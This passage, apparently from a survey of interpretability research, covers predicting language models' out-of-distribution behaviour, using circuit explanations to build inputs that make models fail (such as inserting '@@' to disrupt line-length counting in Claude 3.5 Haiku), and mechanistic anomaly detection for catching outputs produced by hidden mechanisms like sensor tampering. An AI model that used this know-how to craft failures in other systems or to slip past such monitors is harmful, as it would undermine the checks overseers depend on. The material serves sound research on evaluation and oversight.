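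Distance between vectors is also a poor measure of whether the task has changed. In an IOI prompt, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes one token and reverses the right answer, while replacing both occurrences of "John" with "Peter" changes two tokens and leaves it unchanged. Even for images, the balls do not cover the shifts researchers most often worry about. For example, a photograph of a crocodile in water is far in pixel distance from a photograph of one on land.

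A more natural region for text is a list of allowed substitutions, such as every name, object and place that fits an IOI template. Even one template allows too many pairs of clean and patch prompts to check one by one. One might cover them all the way the cubic proof does, by using the structure of attention to check a few simple sequences in place of many complicated ones. For GPT-2 small, such a proof would have to keep worst-case errors from building up across twelve layers of attention heads and MLPs.

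## Can a model's internals predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

Proving that an explanation holds on every input is not yet feasible for language models, but researchers can test an explanation by studying the model on familiar inputs, predicting its behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and checking the prediction. Some studies predict whether the model's answer to a single new prompt is right, while others predict which rule the model will follow on a whole class of new inputs.

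### Carrying a state back to familiar prompts

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers would be correct after the prompts changed (*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*). Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still computes an intermediate result that it relies on when it answers familiar prompts correctly. In the IOI task, that result is whether the name that occurs only once came first or second in the opening pair.

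Suppose the new prompt uses the names of Chinese poets, written in Chinese characters. Li Bai and Du Fu are working at a bank, and Du Fu decides to give someone a drink, so the right position is "first". The method has five steps:

1. Collect verified prompts, which are familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. Use them to find the part of the residual stream that holds the position. In this model it is a 256-dimensional subspace around layers 9 to 12, at the last token of the repeated name's second occurrence.
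2. Run the model on the new prompt and store its state in that subspace.
3. Take a verified prompt, such as one in which Alice and Tom are at a school and Alice gives away a ball. The position here is "second", and the model answers "Tom".
4. Run the verified prompt again with the stored state in place of the original one. If the stored state represents "first", the answer should switch to "Alice".
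5. Repeat with other verified prompts. The share of runs that give the expected name is the score, and a high score predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is right.

Step 1 uses distributed alignment search, which learns a matrix Q whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap in step 4 is

r_swapped = (I − QᵀQ) · r_verified + QᵀQ · r_new

where r_verified and r_new are the residual-stream states on the two prompts and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by QᵀQ keeps only what lies in the subspace, so the swap brings in the position and leaves the rest of the state alone. Training adjusts Q until swaps between verified prompts give the answers that the position account predicts.

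The expected name in step 4 depends on which position the researcher expects the stored state to hold. Huang and colleagues allow the researcher to get this position from either the new prompt or the model's answer to it. Reading it off the prompt amounts to knowing the right answer, and a researcher who knows that could check the model's answer directly. Inferring it from the model's answer avoids this problem, but the method then misses errors where the model computes the wrong position and answers accordingly. Either way, the model has to process the new prompt first.

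Value probing takes less compute because it needs no swaps on the new prompt. The researcher trains a linear classifier on verified prompts to read the variable's value ("first" or "second") from the subspace. On a new prompt, the score is the classifier's probability for the likelier value. A score of 97% suggests a right answer, while 55% means that the state lies near the boundary between the two values and suggests an error. This method also misses errors in which the model's state clearly encodes the wrong value. And a linear classifier can assign a very high probability to a value even when the state is unlike any in its training data.

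### Results on five tasks

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, with two kinds of shift for each.

| Task | What the model has to do | Shifts |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Give the name that occurs once | Chinese names; a rephrased question |
| PriceTag | Decide whether a price lies between two bounds | Another currency sign; typos |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Field names in another language; example cities from a single country |
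| MMLU | Answer a multiple-choice question | Options labelled "Alfa" and "Bravo" instead of A and B; an extra option that says A is correct |
| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter | Longer passages; a rephrased request |

They measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared their methods with the model's own confidence in its output and with probes, which are linear classifiers trained to separate right from wrong answers using the model's internal state. The table shows one shift from each task, and the confidence column gives the best of four variants.

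| Shift | Confidence | Probe at the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag, currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| RAVEL, example cities from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts and raised average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was largest where the other methods performed poorly. The PriceTag probe, for instance, scored 0.955 on familiar prompts, better than counterfactual simulation's 0.907, but fell to 0.627 with the new currency sign. In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues varied the country that the example cities came from. Accuracy was 89% with Vietnamese examples and 72% with Surinamese ones. With the Surinamese examples,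 one confidence measure's AUC-ROC fell from 0.90 to 0.69, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.93.

Value probing was much less reliable, scoring 0.611 on the Chinese names. Counterfactual simulation also gained little on MMLU, and on familiar questions it did slightly worse than confidence (0.785 against 0.810). Questions on law and algebra have little in common except their multiple-choice format, so the only variable available was the position of the chosen option.

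Huang and colleagues chose shifts that make the task harder without changing the steps it requires, so these results provide little evidence about changes that may add a step, such as adding a third person to an IOI sentence.

### Two rules that agree on every training string

Counterfactual simulation examines the model's state on the new prompt. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to forecast behaviour from familiar inputs alone. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

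- **Counting:** a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- **Nesting:** a string is valid if, in addition, no point in it has more closing than opening brackets before it.

Every training string either has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and is correctly nested, like "(())", or fails both conditions, like "((()". A model can therefore classify these strings by counting brackets or by checking nesting. All 270 models classified at least 99% of fresh strings of this kind correctly. A second set of test strings, such as "())(", has equal numbers of brackets in an invalid order, so a model that only counts accepts them and one that checks nesting rejects them. The models ranged from accepting all of these strings to rejecting all of them.

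Li and colleagues forecast which rule a model would follow by looking at where its attention heads attend from the token that ends the string. In some heads, a single threshold on attention separates the violations (positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones) from all other positions. They called a head hierarchical if this separation held on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

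Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no such head (recall 0.68). Hierarchical heads predicted this behaviour with an AUC-ROC of 0.85 on models held out from the analysis.

A forecast from the training settings alone scored higher, at 0.95, because depth and weight decay (a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights) strongly influence which rule a model learns. But when Li and colleagues held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the forecast from settings fell to 0.54, close to chance, while the forecast from the hierarchical heads still scored 0.73.

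### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads cause the nesting behaviour. They ablated every head by forcing it to attend equally to all earlier tokens, and measured how the models' behaviour on the new strings changed. For this test, they sorted the heads by their behaviour on those strings, where violation-detecting heads attend mostly to violations and sign-matching heads attend to the other positions. Ablation made models with violation-detecting heads less likely to follow the nesting rule and models with sign-matching heads more likely to follow it. Both types were more common in models that nest, so the presence of a sign-matching head predicts the nesting rule even though the head interferes with it. Ablating heads one at a time gave the same pattern.

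The forecast used the heads' behaviour on familiar strings, but a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on those strings switch to favouring violations on the new ones. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. The heads used for the forecast may therefore mostly support the rule, and a researcher can identify the ones that oppose it only by looking at the new strings.

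A second experiment separates prediction from causation more clearly. Li and colleagues studied 79 transformers that turn statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Models with an early head that attends to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences tended to move the main auxiliary on new ones (AUC-ROC 0.76). Ablating those heads changed the models' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

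### A leftover circuit

On the new strings, 18 of the 30 one-layer bracket models trained without weight decay followed neither rule. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. This heuristic would be right only about 75% of the time on familiar strings, so these models must have used something better there. All 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay counted brackets instead.

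Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a vestigial circuit, which helped early in training but which the model later learned to override on familiar data. Their evidence is that many one-layer models that ended up counting seem to have judged new strings by the first bracket earlier in training. They inferred this from the models' answers at different stages of training, and did not isolate the components that carry out the heuristic.

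A made-up model shows how such a circuit could escape notice. The model adds two scores and accepts the string if the total is positive. The counting part gives +5 if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and −5 if not. The leftover part gives +2 if the first bracket is opening and −8 if it is closing.

| String | Counting part | Leftover part | Total | Answer | Answer without the leftover part |
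|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(())" (familiar) | +5 | +2 | +7 | Valid | Valid |
| "((()" (familiar) | −5 | +2 | −3 | Invalid | Invalid |
| "))()" (familiar) | −5 | −8 | −13 | Invalid | Invalid |
| "())(" (new) | +5 | +2 | +7 | Valid | Valid |
| ")(()" (new) | +5 | −8 | −3 | Invalid | Valid |

A circuit search based only on the model's answers to familiar strings would discard the leftover part, because removing it changes none of those answers. The resulting circuit would match the model on every familiar string but differ from it on every new string that starts with a closing bracket. Adding more familiar strings to the search would not help, because valid familiar strings never start with a closing bracket.

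Two existing checks might still reveal the leftover part. A search that compares probabilities could detect it, because removing it lowers the model's probability of "valid" for "((()" from 4.7% to 0.7%. Ablating the counting circuit and testing what remains could also reveal it, because in this example the remainder would still get about 75% of familiar strings right, compared with 50% by chance.

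In the trained models with more layers, forcing uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it changed many models' answers to new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits may compensate for this ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. An ablation that has no effect on the discovery distribution is therefore weak evidence that the component is irrelevant elsewhere.

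### Does a stable circuit mean good generalisation?

A model that handles all versions of a task in the same way might be expected to cope better with new versions. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turned this idea into a measurement. Instead of choosing a subset of edges, Sun gives every edge e a score

c(e) = average over prompts of [ L(model without e) − L(model) ]

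where L measures performance on a prompt. Sun calls the full list of scores a soft circuit. To measure stability, Sun divides a task into subtasks, computes a soft circuit for each, and takes the average rank correlation between the circuits of two randomly chosen subtasks. A model is ε-stable if this average exceeds ε for every way of dividing the task under consideration.

The first case study is addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 subtasks defined by the number of digits in each operand. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks form about five groups. Problems with a longer first number fall into a different group from problems with a longer second number, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum. Accuracy also depends on the order. When the model adds a six-digit number and a two-digit number, it gets 70% of problems right if the six-digit number comes first and 47%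 if the two-digit number comes first.

The second case study tested Phi-1.5 on logical expressions such as "not (True)". If "not" is the only operator, extra parentheses never change the value, yet the model's circuits differed significantly between expressions with and without them, and adding parentheses lowered accuracy by 40%. With "and" or "or" in the expression, parentheses can change the value, so Sun considers different circuits appropriate, and accuracy was more stable. The circuits differed significantly in all three cases, but accuracy fell sharply in only one. Nobody could have predicted which one from the circuit differences alone, because interpreting them requires knowing when two subtasks should use the same steps.

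In the third case study, two larger models judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Asking them to reason step by step made them more accurate and their circuits more stable. Here the subtasks were five random portions of one dataset, so the result reflects how much circuits vary between samples, as Sun acknowledges.

In the addition and logic studies, Sun measured circuits and accuracy on the same subtasks, so the results show where a model is weak but do not test whether its circuits can predict accuracy on unexamined subtasks. Different soft circuits may also implement the same algorithm, as the copying circuits in the Pythia models apparently do. Sun regards this duplication as a fault in itself, because learning theory suggests that models with less of it should generalise better.

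### A competition on robust reasoning

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a companion competition to the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems that solve olympiad problems. Each entry receives a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model would still succeed if the problem were changed. The changes include new wording, new variable names, a different setting, irrelevant information and typos. Another kind of change makes the problem unsolvable, and the model should then report that the problem has no solution.

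Entries may use the model's weights, activations, output probabilities or any other statistic. The organisers rank them by accuracy on 30 unpublished problems, with a separate track for models under 10 billion parameters. They tested two baselines on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, a probe on the model's state at the last input token reached 58.37%, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasons reached 69.23%.

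The organisers planned to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026 and hold a workshop on 11 or 12 December, but no final results seem to be public as of 5 December. One team, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), reported its validation scores in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*. Their entry uses a probe that estimates a problem's difficulty from a model's internal state after the model reads it. They trained the probe to predict how long a reference model would reason about each of 497 problems, and the entry predicts that models are robust on the problems the probe rates as easier.

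The difficulty probe got 10 of 14 hidden validation cases right in the small-model track and 14 of 21 in the main track. A baseline that always gave the same answer for each model got 9 and 12 right. The probe's lead was larger on 34 labelled cases, with 28 right against 18, but Ishraq and colleagues had used those cases to decide that easier should mean more robust. They also found that the organisers' probe scored 58.4% when its best layer was picked after seeing the scores, and 55.2% when the layer was picked in a separate selection step.

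The relationship between difficulty and robustness reversed on the MATH dataset, where models were more robust on harder problems. The probe's AUC-ROC was 0.346 there, compared with 0.883 on the olympiad problems. One likely reason is that different changes to the problems decided the labels. On the olympiad problems, models most often lost the "robust" label because they overlooked an added contradiction. On MATH, they usually lost it because of a change of setting, which the organisers had applied more often to easy problems.

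The probe also seems to detect a signal that does not control the model's behaviour. Ishraq and colleagues pushed one model's internal state along the probe's direction, which changed the probe's difficulty estimates in later layers but not the length of the model's reasoning. They tried only one layer and one strength, so a stronger push or one along several directions might still have an effect.

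### Does a useful signal have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues hold that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues argue that a trace left by the algorithm is enough. They compare such a trace to red hair, which is linked to how people respond to painkillers but is not thought to cause the response.

The two studies forecast different things. Li and colleagues compare many models, where a head can show which ones have learned the nesting rule because it can be a by-product of learning it. To find that link, they needed a large set of models whose behaviour on the new strings they could check, which a researcher studying one large language model doesn't have. Huang and colleagues needed only one model, because swaps between verified prompts show whether a variable affects the model's answers.

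Correlations also break down when the conditions that produced them change. The forecast from training settings fell to near chance on new settings, the PriceTag probe failed when the currency changed, and the difficulty probe reversed on MATH. Causal variables held up better in most of the comparisons by Huang and colleagues. However, some states in early layers strongly affected the answer but still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it goes wrong later.

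Swaps should have an advantage over any signal taken from familiar inputs alone when a model contains a leftover circuit. In the made-up bracket model, the counting part registers equal numbers of opening and closing brackets for ")(()". If a researcher copied that state into a run on "((()", the model would answer "valid", even though it answers "invalid" for ")(()" itself. This mismatch would show that something other than counting had decided the answer for ")(()". Nobody seems to have tried this on the 18 trained models that judge new strings by their first bracket, although Li and colleagues have released all 270 bracket models.

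## Can a circuit explanation be used to construct inputs that make the model fail?

If a circuit correctly describes how a model performs a task, researchers should be able to use it to predict which unusual inputs will make the model fail, then write those inputs and check. This kind of test looks for inputs that the model gets wrong, whereas the searches described earlier look for inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree.

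A failure forecast in advance is stronger evidence than one explained afterwards. A researcher who starts from a known failure can look through more than a hundred components for one that contributed to it, and will usually find something that fits. A forecast can turn out to be wrong. How much a successful forecast supports the circuit depends on the ratio

P(failure | the circuit is right) / P(failure | the circuit is wrong)

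If almost any strange input would have broken the model, the ratio is close to 1 and the success means little.

### Repeating the right name

Because their IOI circuit for GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating the correct name as well would confuse the model. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". As a control, they replaced "Mary" with "John" in the inserted sentences.

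| Prompts | Average logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Prompts on which the model prefers "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The extra "Mary" made errors about 33 times as common, while the control shows that an extra sentence alone does not increase errors. The forecast correctly predicted the direction of the effect but overestimated its size. The published algorithm can't select a name when both repeat, so the model should have done no better than chance, but it still preferred "Mary" on more than three-quarters of the prompts.

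The prediction also came from the verbal description of the algorithm. Running the circuit itself would have suggested that the extra sentence does little harm, because of the S2 hacking that Nainani and colleagues later found.

A repeated name can have almost no effect if it appears elsewhere in the sentence. A forum post, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't*, describes a test that put the extra "Mary" in the name of a park and compared "Mary Park" with neutral names such as "Cedar Park" in 128 matched pairs of prompts. GPT-2 small preferred the correct name on 95.4% of the neutral prompts and 94.5% of the prompts with the repeated name, and the logit difference fell by 0.23 on average.

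The duplicate token heads responded to the "Mary" in "Mary Park" about as strongly as they do to a repeated subject, but the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". Predicting the effect of a new sentence would therefore require knowing what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend, which Wang and colleagues list among the things they do not understand.

Researchers have also found IOI failures without using a circuit. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* reports a search through a very large number of ordinary prompts (more than nine million for the larger GPT-2 Medium, judging by its 4,143 failures at a rate of 0.044%). When the subject is Lisa and the right answer is Katie, GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 0.02, versus about 1.82 on the comparison prompts. The published algorithm treats all names alike, so nobody could have derived this failure from it.

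Zhang and colleagues later used their extended IOI circuit to trace part of the cause of such errors. Five attention heads in the first layer alter the model's representation of the right name. The name mover heads then attend to that name less, and the negative name mover heads attend to it more. Transferring this change alone into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors that the extended circuit had recovered. In the example they illustrate, the right name is again Katie. This explanation came after the failures, but a researcher could now measure the change for every name and predict which names GPT-2 small will most often miss.

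### A bracket counter that takes an average

A small circuit for counting brackets gave two successful forecasts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes circuits easier to trace. In one task, the model has to close a flat list with "]" and a nested list with "]]". The circuit works as follows:

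1. Each opening bracket activates an "open bracket" signal.
2. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to the residual stream as an estimate of nesting depth.
3. A second head predicts "]]" if the estimate is above a threshold.

The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets, which suggests two ways to make the model fail. The numbers below are invented and use a threshold of 0.15.

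| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] | ] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] | ]] |

Both attacks worked on the trained model. The long-list attack worked with nothing ablated, and the errors closely followed the size of the depth signal. This is better evidence than failure alone, because the circuit also implies how the error should grow with list length.

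The same attack worked on ordinary dense models of similar capability. Those models may also take an average, but long lists could cause errors in other ways of counting too. The method is hard to apply to larger models because sparse models need, by Gao and colleagues' estimate, 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability.

### Making a model lose count of a line

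In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried a similar attack on a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict where lines end in fixed-width text, the model estimates how many characters have appeared since the last newline, compares this with the usual line width, and checks whether the next word will fit. Some of the attention heads involved attend from each newline to the previous one.

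The researchers then studied these heads on a wider range of text. In git diffs, which record changes to code, the heads sometimes attend to the delimiter "@@" instead of the previous newline. This suggested that "@@" might also disturb the count in ordinary prose. When the researchers inserted it into a prompt without changing the length of the line, it drew the heads' attention and disrupted the newline prediction. Studying the heads only on the original task, line-broken prose, would not have revealed their response to "@@".

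Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same positions to test whether any odd pair would have the same effect. The model had originally given the newline a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered this moderately and left the newline as the top prediction. Seven pairs had a strong effect, including "@@", ">>", "}}" and "||", and most of the seven are associated with code.

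If a randomly chosen pair has a 7 in 180 chance of a strong effect, and the explanation of the heads made one nearly certain for "@@", then the effect was about 26 times as likely under the explanation as under random choice. A more realistic comparison is with someone who guesses that code delimiters are confusing in prose. That person's chance of success would be much higher than 7 in 180, so the ratio would be much smaller.

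The researchers predicted only "@@" in advance. They found the other six pairs through the test and explained them afterwards by showing that pairs which drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the newline more. The illusion also appeared when they asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter.

Similar attacks on image models came earlier. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses a million images to map an image classifier's internal patterns. The map helps explain why adding a baseball to a picture can change its classification from grey whale to great white shark. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* attributes some flaws of this kind to features that two classes share, and notes that people can use the maps to design images that fool the model.

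OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a neuron in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Adding that string to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. This attack was predicted from what one neuron responds to, not from a whole circuit. The atlas is also limited to patterns that occur in the sampled images.

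### Rare carries in addition

For addition, researchers can predict exactly which inputs should cause errors. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to write the first digit before the digits that determine the carries. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B look ahead by only one digit. In 147 + 293, the middle digits add up to 13, which guarantees a carry, so the answer starts with 4. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the carry depends on the last digits. A model that ignores the last digits has to guess between 3 and 4.

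They based this hypothesis on probes, not on a circuit. When the models were generating the first digit of the answer, a linear classifier could read the last digit from their internal states less than 24% of the time. The researchers then tested the hypothesis on five sets of 100 sums. Both models struggled with the first digit in the two sets where the middle digits add up to 9, and succeeded in the other three. The researchers already knew the models were poor at longer sums, but they predicted the role of the 9 before testing it.

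Baeumel and colleagues' forecast of the overall error rate is less convincing, because it treats the 19 possible sums of two digits, 0 to 18, as equally likely. Under that assumption, a model that guesses wrong half the time when the sum is 9 would be 97.4% accurate, which is close to Gemma's 97.1% and not far from Mistral's 94.6%. But if the digits are random, 9 is the most common sum and occurs in 10% of pairs, so a model with one-digit lookahead should be about 95% accurate. That fits Mistral better, but Gemma is more accurate than the hypothesis predicts.

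The earlier *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) did examine a model's components. It found that a one-layer transformer trained on addition works out a typical digit of the answer from only three columns. The model is unreliable on sums such as 445 + 555, where the thousands digit depends on a carry that starts in the units column, one column beyond those three.

The paper describes this failure as predicted by analysis, but it also reports high loss on the same sums during training, and it is unclear which finding came first. Anyone who knows how addition works might also test long chains of carries first.

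The follow-up suggests that a circuit was not needed to find or repair the failure. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) trained new models with two or three layers, identified the carries and borrows on which they failed, and added more examples of these to the training data. Most of the resulting models were more than 99.999% accurate. The researchers worked out how these models do the calculation only afterwards.

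### Searching first and explaining afterwards

Other researchers search for failures first, then use the circuit to look for the cause. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) does this for three-letter acronyms in GPT-2 small, such as completing "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" with "O". Heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 had the largest effects under resample ablation with patch inputs that had a different third word. These heads attend to the third word and copy its first letter.

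The researchers then searched for third words on which the model fails:

1. Start with a prompt that the model completes correctly, and take the embedding of the third word, the vector that represents it at the model's input.
2. Find the nearest embedding that belongs to a real noun, and use the gradient there to estimate which direction would make the model's answer worse.
3. Move the vector from step 1 slightly in that direction. It need not correspond to any word, so small changes can accumulate until a different noun becomes the nearest one.
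4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then convert the final vector to the nearest noun.

This search attacks the full model and does not use the three heads. It produced 1,000 prompts on which the model failed. In these prompts, words beginning with A appeared about six times as often as expected from the original data, and words beginning with S about three times as often.

To find the cause, García-Carrasco and colleagues calculated how much each head's output h raises or lowers the logit of each letter k:

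contribution = W_U[k] · h

where W_U[k] is the vector that the model uses to convert its final state into a logit for k. On the failing prompts with A, all three heads worked against the right answer. Head 10.10 had the largest effect and favoured Q. The results for S were similar.

This is an explanation after the fact, and the circuit contributed little to it. The researchers calculated contributions for every head in the model, so they could have identified head 10.10 without knowing the circuit. Ablating the head on the failing prompts would test more directly whether it causes the errors. The search also shows which letters are common among successful attacks, but not how often the model fails on each letter. Since only one word changes, a researcher could measure that by trying every noun in the list.

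Searching the full model can find failures whose causes lie outside the circuit, and such failures may be common. Zhang and colleagues tested a circuit with 1% of the edges of Gemma-2 2B on difficult science questions. The circuit made the same choice as the model on 80.3% of the questions the model got right, but on only 54.4% of those it got wrong, even though errors made up 38% of the data used to find the circuit. In a separate IOI test, they gave the model's errors half the weight when searching for a circuit. The share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

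An explanation of errors that are already known is more convincing if researchers can use it to repair the model, because the repair could fail. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) used the IOI circuit to explain a model's errors on a task about coloured objects. An intervention based on this explanation raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later attention heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit.

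### Would someone without the circuit have done as well?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough effort, someone could have found their prompts without the circuit. To show that a circuit helps, a study would need to compare attackers who have it with attackers who don't, which the existing studies don't do.

| Study | When the researchers explained the failure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
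| Wang and colleagues | Before the test | The same extra sentences with the other name |
| Gao and colleagues | Before the test | Dense models of similar capability |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Before the test for "@@", afterwards for the other pairs | 180 pairs of characters |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Before the targeted test | Sums in which one digit of lookahead is enough |
| Quirke and Barez (2023) | Unclear | Sums with shorter chains of carries |
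| García-Carrasco and colleagues | Afterwards | The letters in the original data |

These comparisons vary the input or the model, but not what the attacker knows. A direct test could give two groups the same model, amount of time and number of model runs, but show the circuit to only one group. Each group would submit a fixed number of rules for making the model fail, such as "repeat the right name in a separate sentence", before anyone tested the rules on fresh prompts. Unsuccessful rules would then count as well as successful ones. A third group could receive a plausible but false circuit, because any diagram might help people think of unusual inputs.

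An automated search with the same number of runs would be another baseline for circuit-guided attacks, and it would be hard to beat on some of these tasks. There are only 9,025 pairs of printable keyboard characters, so a researcher could try all of them in the line-breaking prompt. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Testing every input in such tasks often takes little compute. A circuit should give an attacker a larger advantage on long and varied inputs, which nobody can test exhaustively, but researchers have far fewer circuits for those.

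## Can one detect that an input is being handled by an unexpected mechanism?

When inputs are too long and varied to test in advance, researchers can try checking each one as the model processes it. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs produced by a different internal mechanism from the one the model uses on trusted inputs, even if the outputs look normal. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it holds internally.

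### The diamond in the vault

In Christiano's example, a model predicts what several cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras, the model may correctly predict that the diamond will still appear on screen. Nobody could tell from the predicted pictures that anything was wrong. The proposed check has three steps:

1. Collect trusted inputs on which the diamond appears on camera only because it is in the vault.
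2. Find an explanation of why the model predicts that appearance. For example, the model may represent a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light into the cameras.
3. On a new input, ask whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

Suppose the thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames. The picture stays the same, but the explanation no longer applies because the atoms are arranged differently.

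Let f(x) measure the behaviour of interest, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear, and let E[f] be its average on trusted inputs. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the factors that make f vary on trusted inputs. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model may process a strange input in the normal way or an ordinary-looking one in an abnormal way.

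The check requires an explanation of only one behaviour, not a full understanding of the model. Nobody needs to list the ways of tampering with a camera or identify the new mechanism. People don't have to be able to read the explanation, as long as a program can find and apply it. Christiano suggests that causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method for testing explanations, could supply the necessary definition of an explanation.

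### Which reasons count as normal?

A behaviour can have several causes even on trusted inputs, and a few of those inputs may involve tampering. ARC therefore assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the behaviour. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour could be the complete set of good ones. The detector flags a new input if at least one such set fails to explain the output.

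For example, suppose reasons A, B and C account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases, and ε is 1%. The sets that explain at least 99% are {A, B} and {A, B, C}. An output caused by B passes because both sets contain B. The rule flags an output caused by C because {A, B} leaves it unexplained. C may be tampering or a rare but harmless reason, and the rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

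False alarms become more serious when the model does something new and useful. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, it was always safe because nobody touched it. When an AI system later stops a thief with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering.

Christiano suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether no thief comes or the defence stops one, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is there. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to fake each reading separately. A detector could therefore check whether the diamond's presence is still the common cause of the readings, and ignore the earlier events that kept it there. ARC had mostly set this idea aside pending a better account of explanations.

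In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (online by May 2026), a researcher at ARC writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to understand why models perform well, though many of the researcher's colleagues remain optimistic. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all.

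Some parts of a network may also have no deeper explanation. ARC's 2024 example is the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess, which a network may simply have tuned to match the results of many games. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi argues that once some features need no explanation, it is unclear which ones do. In a 2026 reply, someone back at ARC says the answers are now much clearer and easier to falsify.

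### What existing detectors compute

Most experiments record something about how the model processes trusted inputs and measure how far a new input departs from it. This method doesn't require an explanation of that processing.

| Detector | What it records | What it treats as suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | The model's activations | Activations far from those on trusted inputs |
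| Attribution | The estimated effect of ablating each attention head | An unusual pattern of effects |
| Influence on a trusted set | How the loss changes when the weights change slightly | Changes that don't correlate with those on trusted inputs |
| Circuit disagreement | The outputs of the model and of a known circuit | A large difference between them |

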